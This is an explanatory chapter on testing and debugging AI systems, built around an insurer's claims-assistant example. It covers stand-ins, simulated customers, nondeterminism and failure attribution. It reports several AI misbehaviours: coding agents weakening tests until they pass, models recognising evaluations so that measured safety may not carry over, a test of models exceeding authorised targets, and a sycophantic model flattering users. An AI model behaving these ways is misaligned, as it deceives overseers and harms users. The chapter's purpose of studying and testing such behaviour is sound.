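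The letter writer is harder to specify because politeness has no exact definition, but the insurer can require every letter to state the payment that the rule computed. Kästner and colleagues say that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either, and that engineers manage with informal ones they could make precise if they had to. The AI Alliance calls free text "the worst possible interface you can use" between components, and recommends restricting each model's inputs and outputs and leaving logic to ordinary code. Version B uses free text for the customer's input and the letter, but the parts that determine the payment pass numbers and short fields to each other.

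### Compounding error

A learned part can have a clear specification and still violate it on some inputs, so tests can at best show that it is right most of the time. These error rates add up. Suppose the insurer replaces its policy finder with a trained model too, so that version B has three learned parts, each right 98 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and any one of them spoils the letter, the share of correct letters is

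0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94.

With 200,000 claims a year, nearly 12,000 customers would get a wrong letter. For 99 percent of letters to be right, each part would have to be right about 99.7 percent of the time.

If the parts did not err independently, the share of wrong letters would be barely higher at most. It would be 6 percent if the parts never erred on the same claim, and only 2 percent if they always erred together, for instance because the same blurred photographs misled them all. The assumption that any error makes the letter wrong is also too strict. If the reader misreads a fourteen-hour delay as fifteen hours, the payment stays the same.

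Version A has only one part, but it also has to read documents, find the threshold and write a letter, and it can go wrong at each step. Its developer sees only the final error rate, while version B's developer can measure each part and work on the worst one. The parts are also easier to test on many cases, because a program can compare the reader's "14.0" with the right answer, whereas a person has to read a letter to check it.

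Adding a part to catch errors can make a system worse. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) describes a recommender in which a language model ranked products for typical users. When a second model criticised the ranking and the first revised it, a standard measure of quality fell by 3.8 percent, at roughly four times the cost. The second model had no independent source of truth, so it added mistakes to a ranking that was often already right. A short program that checks the sum in the letter does have an independent source, because it compares that sum with the one from the eligibility rule.

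### Entanglement

Parts can affect each other even when their code is separate. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Within a single model, changing one input may alter the weight training gives to all the others. Separate models can also become entangled when one learns to correct another's mistakes.

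Suppose version B's document reader tends to leave the tourist tax off hotel bills, and the insurer trains a small model to add it back. Later the insurer buys a better reader that includes the tax. The new reader passes more of its own tests than the old one did, but the small model still adds the tax, so the insurer pays it twice. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can create a deadlock in which improving any one component makes the system worse.

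The caption system showed a similar effect. For a photograph of a teddy bear, it wrote that the bear was sitting on a computer, although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the system wrote a worse caption, which described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of teams at Microsoft, reports that people who build separate models for one system have to work closely together for this reason. *Fixes That Fail* found that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after developers have retrained them.

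Parts made of ordinary code can also behave differently together than they do when tested alone. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of an agent system in which a memory module reset the random number generator shared by the whole program. This changed the results of two other modules that relied on random choices, though neither exchanged data with the memory module.

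The strength of entanglement varies a good deal between systems. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model, such as planning instructions, a memory and access to tools. A small model scored 0.233 on a set of questions with tools alone and 0.177 with all five additions. But a formula that gave each addition a fixed effect, whatever else was present, explained 92 percent of the variation, so a developer could have judged most additions separately. *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) reports the opposite for a question-answering system, in which three improvements gave no benefit when added singly but together cut the share of questions the system declined to answer from 40 to 2 percent.

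A developer can limit entanglement by design. Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a version of a model's output until the teams that use it have checked the new one, though those teams work with older results in the meantime. Version B also limits entanglement by placing a hand-written rule between its two trained models. The rule doesn't learn, so it can't adapt to the reader's mistakes. A better reader should therefore mean better payments, unless someone adds a correction to the rule like the one for the tourist tax. Amershi and colleagues found that some teams with several models used layers of separate modules to make errors easier to analyse, despite the entanglement.

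### Correct parts, wrong whole

Even if every part meets its specification and no unintended information passes between them, the specifications may not fit together. For instance, the document reader may correctly report that a flight left twelve and a half hours late, and the policy finder may correctly return a threshold of twelve hours. If the policy counts the delay on arrival, and the flight arrived only eleven and a half hours late, the insurer pays a claim it doesn't owe.

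Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, worked out when this can happen to systems whose parts estimate probabilities. Suppose one part gives the Republican a 0.6 chance of winning an election and another gives the Democrat 0.6. Each number is a possible probability, but if exactly one of the two candidates must win, the two numbers should add up to 1. Kotawala proved that, if the system takes each number from the part responsible for it, coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole for all inputs exactly when any answers that satisfy each part's own constraints also satisfy the constraints between parts. The election example fails this condition because each part only requires its own number to be between 0 and 1.

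The theorem also suggests measuring how far the system's combined answer lies from *M*\* and moving it to the nearest point in *M*\*. In the election example, that point is (0.5, 0.5). This makes the numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate, and someone has to write down the constraint first. The insurer can add a field for whether a delay refers to departure or arrival, and reject any claim where the reader and the policy differ. For some systems, developers can write such agreements as formal contracts and prove that they are compatible.

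An interface may also leave out important information. If the airline's email says that it has already refunded the hotel, version B's four-field record has no field for this, and the rule will pay the customer again. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) makes the same point about chains of language models, where a later model may be unable to recover distinctions that an earlier one dropped. Version A has an advantage here because it has the whole email when it writes the letter.

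Kästner and colleagues conclude that engineers also have to test the assembled system, even in traditional software. So the insurer should test some complete claims as well as the separate parts, and choose claims that explore the points where parts meet. Developers of agents seem to do too little of this. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that most of agent developers' tests are conventional regression tests, which are rerun after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything. Tests of behaviour over several steps were much less systematic.

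### Parts that exist only in the documentation

All of this assumes that the parts in the plan are also in the program. In *The Testability Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this for 59 popular GitHub projects that call themselves cognitive architectures. These systems surround a language model with modules named after mental abilities, such as planning or "theory of mind". The researchers listed every Python file mentioned in each project's main documentation and looked for it in the code.

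| What the documentation mentions | Projects |
|---|---|
| No code files | 13 (22%) |
| Only files that exist | 21 (36%) |
| At least one file that doesn't exist | 25 (42%) |

In the 25 projects with missing files, the median share missing was 8 percent, and the highest was about 80 percent. Outdated documentation explains few of the cases, since 159 of the 186 missing files had never existed in the project's visible history. The researchers had wrongly predicted that at least half of the projects would have missing files, though the share is 54 percent if the 13 projects that mention no files are excluded. The sample covers one fashionable type of project on one site, so it is weak evidence about commercial software.

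A module can also exist and do nothing useful. In the system that Chen, Zhang and colleagues audited, the documentation described 25 mental mechanisms. For 18 of them, the value the module computed never reached the system's output. One module was connected to four others but never called them. Another had a "broadcast" function that contained no instructions. The researchers used language models for the initial reading of the code and didn't measure how reliable the models were, but they checked 11 of the modules by experiment.

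Separate tests can miss this kind of fault because a module may compute the right value but the rest of the program may ignore it. The insurer can check for it in version B by manually changing the rule's payment from £180 to £190 and seeing whether the letter changes. Voas and Miller's software automated a similar check. It stopped a program partway through, replaced one value with a random one, and recorded how often the final output changed.

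## Mocks and other stand-ins for parts and surroundings

To test one part alone, a tester has to supply whatever it normally gets from the others. Version B's eligibility rule, for example, needs a record from the document reader and a threshold from the policy finder. A stand-in is a simple replacement that supplies these inputs during a test. Programmers often call any stand-in a mock, but Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, uses "mock" for only one kind and calls stand-ins in general "test doubles", after film stunt doubles.

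### What each kind can check

The first four definitions in this table follow Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*. The fifth kind is common in tests of AI systems.

| Stand-in | What it does | Example for the claims assistant | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Returns fixed answers | A reader that always reports a 14-hour delay | The rule's payment for that record |
| Fake | Works, but in a simplified way | A policy finder with twenty contracts in memory | How the other parts handle many different claims |
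| Spy | Acts as a stub and records the calls it receives | A mail system that stores letters instead of sending them | Which letters went to whom |
| Mock | Compares calls with expectations set in advance | A payment system that expects one payment of £180 | Whether the assistant made that call and no other |
| Recorded response | Replays what the real part once returned | The reader's saved output for old claims | How the rule handles real output from that date |

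Checking the calls a program makes is useful when the final result doesn't reveal a fault. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, describe a program that charges a bank card and may try up to three times if the bank doesn't answer. In the test, a stand-in for the bank times out on the first request and approves the second. A faulty program ignores the approval and sends a third request, but it still reports that the payment succeeded, as a correct program would. A test that checks only the result therefore passes, but a mock that expects exactly two requests exposes the fault.

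In *Test Doubles*, a guide to testing practice at Google, Trenk and Bly recommend checking a program's calls only where necessary, mainly for actions that change something outside the program, such as sending an email. A mock can show that a program called a sorting routine, but not that the numbers ended up in order.

### Where a stand-in fits

A stand-in has to accept the same requests as the real part and return answers in the same form, so someone must have defined that form. Trenk and Bly use the term "seam" for a place where a test can swap one part for another. Version B has a seam at every interface. A tester can replace the reader to test the rule, or replace the rule to see how the letter writer handles a payment of one penny.

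In Version A, the tester can use stand-ins only at the system's edges. She can write the documents the model receives, replace any database or payment system it uses, or replace the whole model to test the program that emails its letters. But she can't replace only the model's reading of the boarding pass, because that step doesn't produce a defined record. Researchers can overwrite a network's activations, but they first have to work out what those numbers represent.

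### Replacing the model

Suppose the document reader takes four seconds per claim and the insurer has 5,000 tests of the code around it. Running these tests one after another with the real reader takes about five and a half hours. With a stub they might take seconds, so a programmer can run them after every change. Meszaros describes a project in which replacing a database with tables in memory made the tests 50 times faster. A stub also returns the same record every time, so if a test passes on Monday and fails on Friday, the programmer can rule out a different answer from the model and look for a change in the code.

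The AI Alliance recommends using stand-ins in all tests of single components that depend on a model, but never in acceptance tests of the complete system. Its guide adds that fixed answers were not always practical at Netflix, where some stand-ins had to produce varied output within set limits and the tests had to allow for the variation.

### What a passing test proves

Let *P* be the part under test, *R* the real part it depends on and *S* the stand-in. A passing test shows that *P* gives the right result when it is connected to *S*. The result also holds for *R* if

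*S*(*q*) = *R*(*q*) for every request *q* that *P* makes during the test.

This condition is stricter than necessary, because some differences don't matter. If the fake reader reports a delay of 14 hours and the real one reports 14.2, the payment is the same. But the tester has to know which differences are harmless. A passing test with a stand-in proves that *P* is correct in the tested cases if the real part behaves like the stand-in, but gives no evidence that the real part behaves that way.

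For example, the programmer who tests version B's eligibility rule might write a fake reader that always returns a complete record. Suppose that for 3 percent of claims, the real reader returns a malformed record that the rule cannot process, such as one with the word "fourteen" in place of the number or with no currency. Every test with the fake reader passes, however many the programmer runs, but in use version B fails on about 300 of every 10,000 claims. The rule of three bounds only the failure rate with the fake reader. Testing with the real reader would reveal the problem quickly, because the chance that 100 independent claims include at least one malformed record is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

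A crash would be noticeable. But if the programmer wrote the rule to treat a missing delay as zero, the rule will refuse the claim, and the letter writer will tell the customer that her flight was on time, even if it was late.

### Keeping a stand-in accurate

The simplest remedy is a stub that returns bad records on purpose, which Meszaros calls a saboteur. The programmer can use one to check that the rule sends a record with no currency to a clerk. The AI Alliance also recommends stand-ins that return unacceptable answers, but someone has to think of each kind of bad answer first.

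Recorded responses avoid this difficulty. If the insurer saves the reader's output for 10,000 real claims and replays it to the rule, the recording will contain about 300 malformed records, including kinds that nobody expected. Ning and colleagues point out that recording requires a real part that runs, and cite an earlier finding that 83 percent of tests with mocks exist because the real part is unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up. This is less of a problem with a document reader, which the insurer can usually run for a small fee per page. Recordings go out of date, so the insurer has to record the output again when it installs a new reader.

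Another remedy is a contract test, which runs the same checks on the stand-in and on the real part. Python Speed's *Fast tests for slow services* suggests running the slow checks on the real service once a night, or when the relevant code changes. A trained reader and a fake one won't return identical records, so their contract has to check the record's form, such as "every field is present and the delay is a number". If the insurer tests the real reader on 100 new documents each night, a reader that malforms 3 percent of its records will pass on only about one night in twenty. To catch wrong numbers, the insurer also needs some documents with known answers.

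Somebody also has to maintain the stand-in. Trenk and Bly give this job to the team that owns the real part, since that team knows when the part's behaviour changes. Meszaros advises keeping at least one test that uses no stand-in.

### Mocks written by coding agents

Mocks became popular at Google because libraries let engineers create them in a single line of code. After several years, according to Trenk and Bly, engineers found that tests that used mocks "required constant effort to maintain while rarely finding bugs". Many now prefer to use real parts when these are fast and predictable, and fakes when they aren't.

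Coding agents, language-model agents that write and change programs, may be overusing mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits, or saved changes, made in 2025 to 2,168 software projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of those by coding agents added mocks or other stand-ins, compared with 26 percent of the rest. The agents mostly used mocks, while other developers used more fakes and spies.

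The higher share doesn't show that the agents used too many mocks, because they may have worked on code that needed more of them. The researchers could also identify an agent only if the commit named it as an author. Ning and colleagues provide better evidence of a problem. They removed the stand-ins from 165 sets of tests in Java and Python, asked language models and coding agents to write new stand-ins, and compared these with the originals, which developers had written and checked.

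The language model DeepSeek-v4-pro did the task both alone and inside mini-SWE-agent, an agent that could run the tests and revise its work. When the model worked alone, 86.5 percent of the Python test cases passed, compared with 96 percent inside the agent. But the model reproduced 72 percent of the developers' checks on calls alone and only 37 percent inside the agent. In Java, the drop was smaller, from 61 to 54 percent.

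Two good testers may check different things, so a missing check isn't always a mistake. But an agent that revises a test until it passes can succeed by making the test less demanding. An insurer that lets an agent write version B's tests should therefore look at what the stand-ins return and what the tests check, as well as the pass rate.

### Replacing the world

Developers also keep the real model and replace what it acts on. If version A can issue payments itself, the insurer needs to know what it will do when a customer submits the same hotel bill twice. A simulated payment system lets the insurer test this without using real money. Programmers call this kind of simulator a fake. The Clean Code Blog (2014) classes simulators as fakes because, unlike stubs, they respond differently to different data.

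Writing a fake for every tool an agent might use takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, a 2023 system by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, reduced that work by having a language model generate the tools' replies. A tester could describe a bank's payment tool in words, without coding it or connecting to a bank, and watch an agent use it.

τ-bench, a benchmark that Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, uses a language model to simulate a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent, a second language model, works for an airline or a shop and has a database and a set of company policies. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench (2025), also lets the simulated customer act on the shared environment.

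*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how 451 people and 31 language models played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The models were more polite and gave all their details at once. When the agent made a mistake, people pushed back, while the models quietly tried something else. The researchers conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than with people.

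The best simulated customer scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better, and four models trained specially to imitate people scored only 46.9 to 67.2. However, some simulated customers that were unconvincing in conversation still gave a fair estimate of how often the agent succeeded. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with an average difference of 8.1 points between groups of people.

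The 451 people were also stand-ins, since they were paid to play a role and had no flight to catch. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench tells the simulated customer to end the conversation only once it has achieved its goal, whereas real customers sometimes give up. If version A asks for the same airline email three times, a simulated customer will send it three times, and the insurer will record a successful claim.

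*Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested the same agent with different models playing the customer and found that the agent's measured performance depended on the model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that agents do worse with customers simulated by models trained on real conversations than with the usual cooperative ones.

A simulated customer has to follow its instructions as well as behave realistically. *UserProxyBench* scores this separately and found that the customer broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of the runs in which the agent succeeded. If a customer reveals a booking number that the agent was supposed to ask for, the agent may pass a test it would otherwise have failed. Some developers also train agents on conversations with simulated customers, and those agents may learn habits that work only on simulated customers.

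### Models that notice the test

Trenk and Bly write that a program shouldn't be able to distinguish a fake from the real thing. Ordinary code rarely can, because it uses only the data its programmer specified. For example, Version B's eligibility rule treats a claim from "Test Customer 7" like any other. But a language model's output can depend on any of the text it receives, including a strange name, a suspiciously round hotel bill or a booking system with only one booking. The condition *S*(*q*) = *R*(*q*) must therefore hold even for details the tester considers irrelevant.

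Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers often look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Apollo Research found signs of it in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, uses the related term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

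A model may write that it is probably in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, so the 41.1 percent is not the share of results that are wrong. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so it may have noticed more often than the 41.1 percent suggests.

Uncertainty about whether a model recognises a test makes good results harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The newer model may be better at staying within limits or at recognising this kind of test, and the two percentages don't show how much each contributed. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability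 across settings, and clarified which of its tests it had built after training.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising tests, so the improvement may not carry over to real workplaces.

Discarding the suspicious runs doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have recognised the test in other runs without writing so. Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean runs and discards the 411 in which the model mentions a test. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 0.3 to about 0.5 percent, but this bound applies to real use only if the model recognised the test in few of the remaining 589 runs. A more informative experiment presents the same situation with and without obvious signs of a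 test. If the model behaves worse without the signs, they matter, but if it behaves the same, it may have recognised both versions as tests.

Dividing the system into parts reduces the problem, because each model receives less text. Version B's letter writer gets a name, a payment and a reason, all of which the insurer can copy from a real claim. The rule that decides the payment responds only to what its code checks for.

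The insurer can also test version A realistically if it only writes letters. The insurer can give the model real claims as they arrive and replace only the mail system, using a spy that stores the letters. The model receives nothing after writing a letter, so its inputs are the same in the test as in real use.

Agents that work in many steps are harder to test this way, because they see the result of each action before choosing the next. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour with a "deployment simulation" based on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Such recordings provide realistic requests and files, but they contain results only for the earlier agent's actions. If the new model runs a different command, the tester has to run that command in a copy of the original system or have a simulator invent the result, and a mistake in either may reveal to the model that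 it is being tested.

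## Finding the fault when a system fails

Engineers call a wrong result a failure and the defect that causes it a fault. When the claims assistant refuses a hotel bill that the insurer should pay, the refusal is the failure. The fault may be a wrong threshold in the contract database, or weights that make a model read a smudged 14 as an 11. Debugging has four steps: reproduce the failure, locate the fault, repair it, and check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

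Locating the fault is usually the hardest step when a system contains a trained model. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) observe in *iNNspector* that deep learning often has "no definite connection between an error and its source". Stoica and colleagues add that the root of a wrong answer is hard to find even with access to all of a model's parameters. They argue that a mechanic can find the broken part of a car because detailed specifications describe how each part should work.

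### Reproducing the failure

A programmer who can reproduce a failure can vary the input to find which parts of it cause the failure. Failures in version B's eligibility rule are easy to reproduce because the rule computes the same payment from the same record every time. A language model may write a correct letter on the second try, which makes its failures harder to reproduce.

The same prompt can produce different text partly by design. Language models usually choose each word piece at random, favouring the more probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable piece, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. It often doesn't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

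Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which depend on how many other people are using the server. When two word pieces are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

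Thinking Machines found that a server gives exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same batch twice. When answers vary in ordinary text generation, the cause is therefore not the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which many engineers had blamed.

To measure the effect, the company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 word pieces, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software,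 55 with the first fixed version and 42 with an improved one.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors, like batch size, change a model's answers, especially when the model writes out long reasoning first.

An insurer that rents version A can't recreate the load on somebody else's server, so it has to rerun the claim many times. If a claim fails in 2 percent of runs, 20 reruns have a one-in-three chance of showing the failure, and about 150 reruns have a 95 percent chance. Version B's document reader has the same problem, but the insurer can save each record that the reader produces. An engineer can then feed the faulty record to the eligibility rule as often as she likes without reproducing the reader's error.

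### Correcting one part at a time

Saved records also help locate the fault. In the substitution method, an engineer replaces one part's output with the correct output, reruns the parts that follow, and checks whether the failure disappears. This works wherever the system has an interface at which an output can be replaced.

Suppose version B has sent 100 wrong letters, and clerks write out what each part should have produced. The engineer corrects one part at a time, then tries each pair of parts on the letters that are still wrong.

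| Output corrected | Failures that vanish |
|---|---|
| Document reader alone | 40 |
| Policy finder alone | 25 |
| Eligibility rule alone | 0 |
| Letter writer alone | 10 |
| Two parts together, but neither alone | 25 |

The insurer should start with the reader, because a perfect reader would prevent 40 of the 100 failures. A perfect reader and a perfect policy finder together would prevent at least 65, and up to 90 if the last 25 failures all involve those two components.

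Each of those 25 failures has more than one cause. Suppose a flight left fourteen hours late, but the reader reports eleven hours and the policy finder returns a threshold of 24 hours instead of twelve. The customer gets her money only if the engineer corrects both components. Correcting only the reader leaves fourteen hours below the threshold of 24, and correcting only the policy finder leaves eleven hours below the threshold of twelve.

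A corrected output has to be correct for the input that the part received. If a clerk replaced the letter writer's output with the letter that the customer should have got, all 100 failures would disappear, and the engineer would wrongly attribute failures caused by misread boarding passes to the letter writer. The engineer should also rerun the 100 claims without corrections, because some failures may disappear by chance.

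Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied the method to the photograph-captioning system described earlier. They paid people online to correct the output of each of its three models for 1,000 images and to judge the captions. The people who corrected the sentences didn't see the photograph, because it wasn't part of the input to the model that generated them.

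| Output corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Candidate sentences | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The experiment showed that the choice of caption mattered more than the list, the opposite of what the system's designers had expected. The complete set of corrections cost $1,850. Even a perfect chooser would have failed on about 19 percent of images, for which most of the people found no good caption among the ten best candidates.

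Improving one part sometimes made the result worse, as with the teddy bear. When people corrected only the activities in the list, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. The sentence model handled some of the correct words poorly and wrote captions such as "A woman holding an office". Nushi and colleagues concluded that developers would have to improve the two models together. Substitution can reveal this kind of entanglement before anyone spends months building a better part. But it simulates a perfect part, so the gains in the table are upper estimates of what a real improvement would bring.

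In version A, the insurer can change only the input, for example by replacing a photographed boarding pass with a typed one. If the letter is then correct, the model probably misread the photograph. But the typed pass may also differ in layout or wording, so this is weaker evidence than a corrected record.

### Tracing failures in teams of agents

Some developers divide work among several language-model agents that send each other messages. The log of such a system is in plain English, but the mistake that made a run fail can still be hard to find. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that failed runs often finish without any error message. One mistake also leads to many others, so an engineer reading the log has to work out which of them mattered.

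Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to measure how well language models can identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. For each run, experts marked the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the run succeed. Labelling took the three experts about 84 hours in total. The best automatic method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs, but the right step in only 14.2 percent.

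Results have improved since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace backwards from the wrong final answer to see which steps used information from which others. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Their method identified the faulty step in 50.0 percent of runs by automatically assembled teams and in 32.8 percent of the generally longer runs by a hand-built team.

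The earlier study used GPT-4o, an old model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to name the step that caused the failure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the automatically assembled teams, at 52.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hand-built one, at 39.3 percent. The 2026 percentages are consistent with a test set about half the size of the earlier one, so a difference of a few points between the two studies means little. The 2026 study didn't test GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may do better.

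Faults are harder to find in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a hotel's nightly price for the cost of two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the hotel total. The best of six methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step at fault in 24.1 percent of runs. It identified the responsible agent in 51.1 percent, compared with the 40.3 percent that would come from always guessing the agent most often at fault in that type of task.

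People also have trouble identifying the step that caused a failure. When two annotators labelled the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time. In another dataset, from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three annotators agreed on 16.2 percent of the steps that any of them marked as causing a failure. A low score for a model may therefore partly reflect doubtful labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the labels in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones.

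Some of the disagreement is about what "the cause" means. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, LongRCA Bench attributes the failure to the step that introduced the error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the check failed. Which answer is more useful to a developer may depend on which agent she can more easily improve.

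More complete logs make faults easier to find. Many logs contain only what each agent wrote, and Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that this was too little to identify the cause reliably in at least 21 percent of the Who&When runs. In their own dataset of 220 failures, adding the agents' inputs and a description of the system raised the share of correctly identified steps from about 17 to 30 percent. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised it to 33 percent.

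Rerunning matters because a cause inferred from a log is only a hypothesis. Ma and colleagues test it by editing the suspect message or plan, keeping everything before it, and rerunning the system from there. This is close to the substitution method, except that a language model supplies the correction. With these edits, 18 to 28 percent of failed attempts succeeded on two sets of general tasks, and 49 percent on a set of maths problems. They also found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed.

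The same thing can happen in version B. Suppose the delay was thirteen hours and the threshold ten, but the reader reports eleven and the policy finder returns twelve. The rule refuses the claim, but correcting either number would get it paid. The refusal therefore has no single cause, though the insurer can still ask which part is cheaper to improve.

Developers can also use logs to count kinds of failure across many runs. Cemri and colleagues did this in 2025 for the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an analysis of just over 200 runs:

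- poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, 41.8 percent
- agents working at cross purposes, 36.9 percent
- missing or inadequate checks of the result, 21.3 percent

The MAST dataset has since grown to 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because capable individuals can also fail in a badly designed organisation. That seems right when a check is missing, because no agent will perform a check that nobody has assigned. It is less obvious when instructions are vague, because a better model may guess or ask what the developer meant. A developer can learn from these shares what commonly goes wrong, but she still has to find out what went wrong in her run.

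### Comparing versions of a single model

For a single model, the usual method is to compare a model that fails with an earlier one that doesn't. If version A wrote correct letters in March and wrong ones in April, the insurer can give April's claims to March's model. If March's model also fails, the cause is probably a change in the claims. If it succeeds, the cause is something that changed between the two models. A developer who has saved 64 successive models can find the first bad one in about six tests by testing the middle one, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating.

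This identifies a change but not necessarily which part of it caused the failure, since a new version of a model often combines several changes. To separate their effects, the developer can remove one, such as an added batch of training data, and retrain the model. Three changes allow eight combinations, counting the one with no changes, and each may need its own training run. The substitution method only requires rerunning the system for each combination, which takes far less computation. Customers who rent the model can't retrain it this way.

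OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which changes to a model may have interacted. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and users' feedback. OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI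 also thought users' ratings had probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a rollback, a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback works even when nobody has found the exact fault, as long as the old version didn't have it. But the developer also loses the update's improvements, and if it never finds the cause, the next update may bring the fault back.

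### Faults outside the model

A model can give wrong answers even when nothing is wrong with its weights. Between August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problems to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

1. From August 5, the company's routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent.
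2. From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to word pieces that didn't belong, so that a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer.
3. Also in late August, new code for choosing word pieces exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The software sometimes dropped the most probable piece from consideration.

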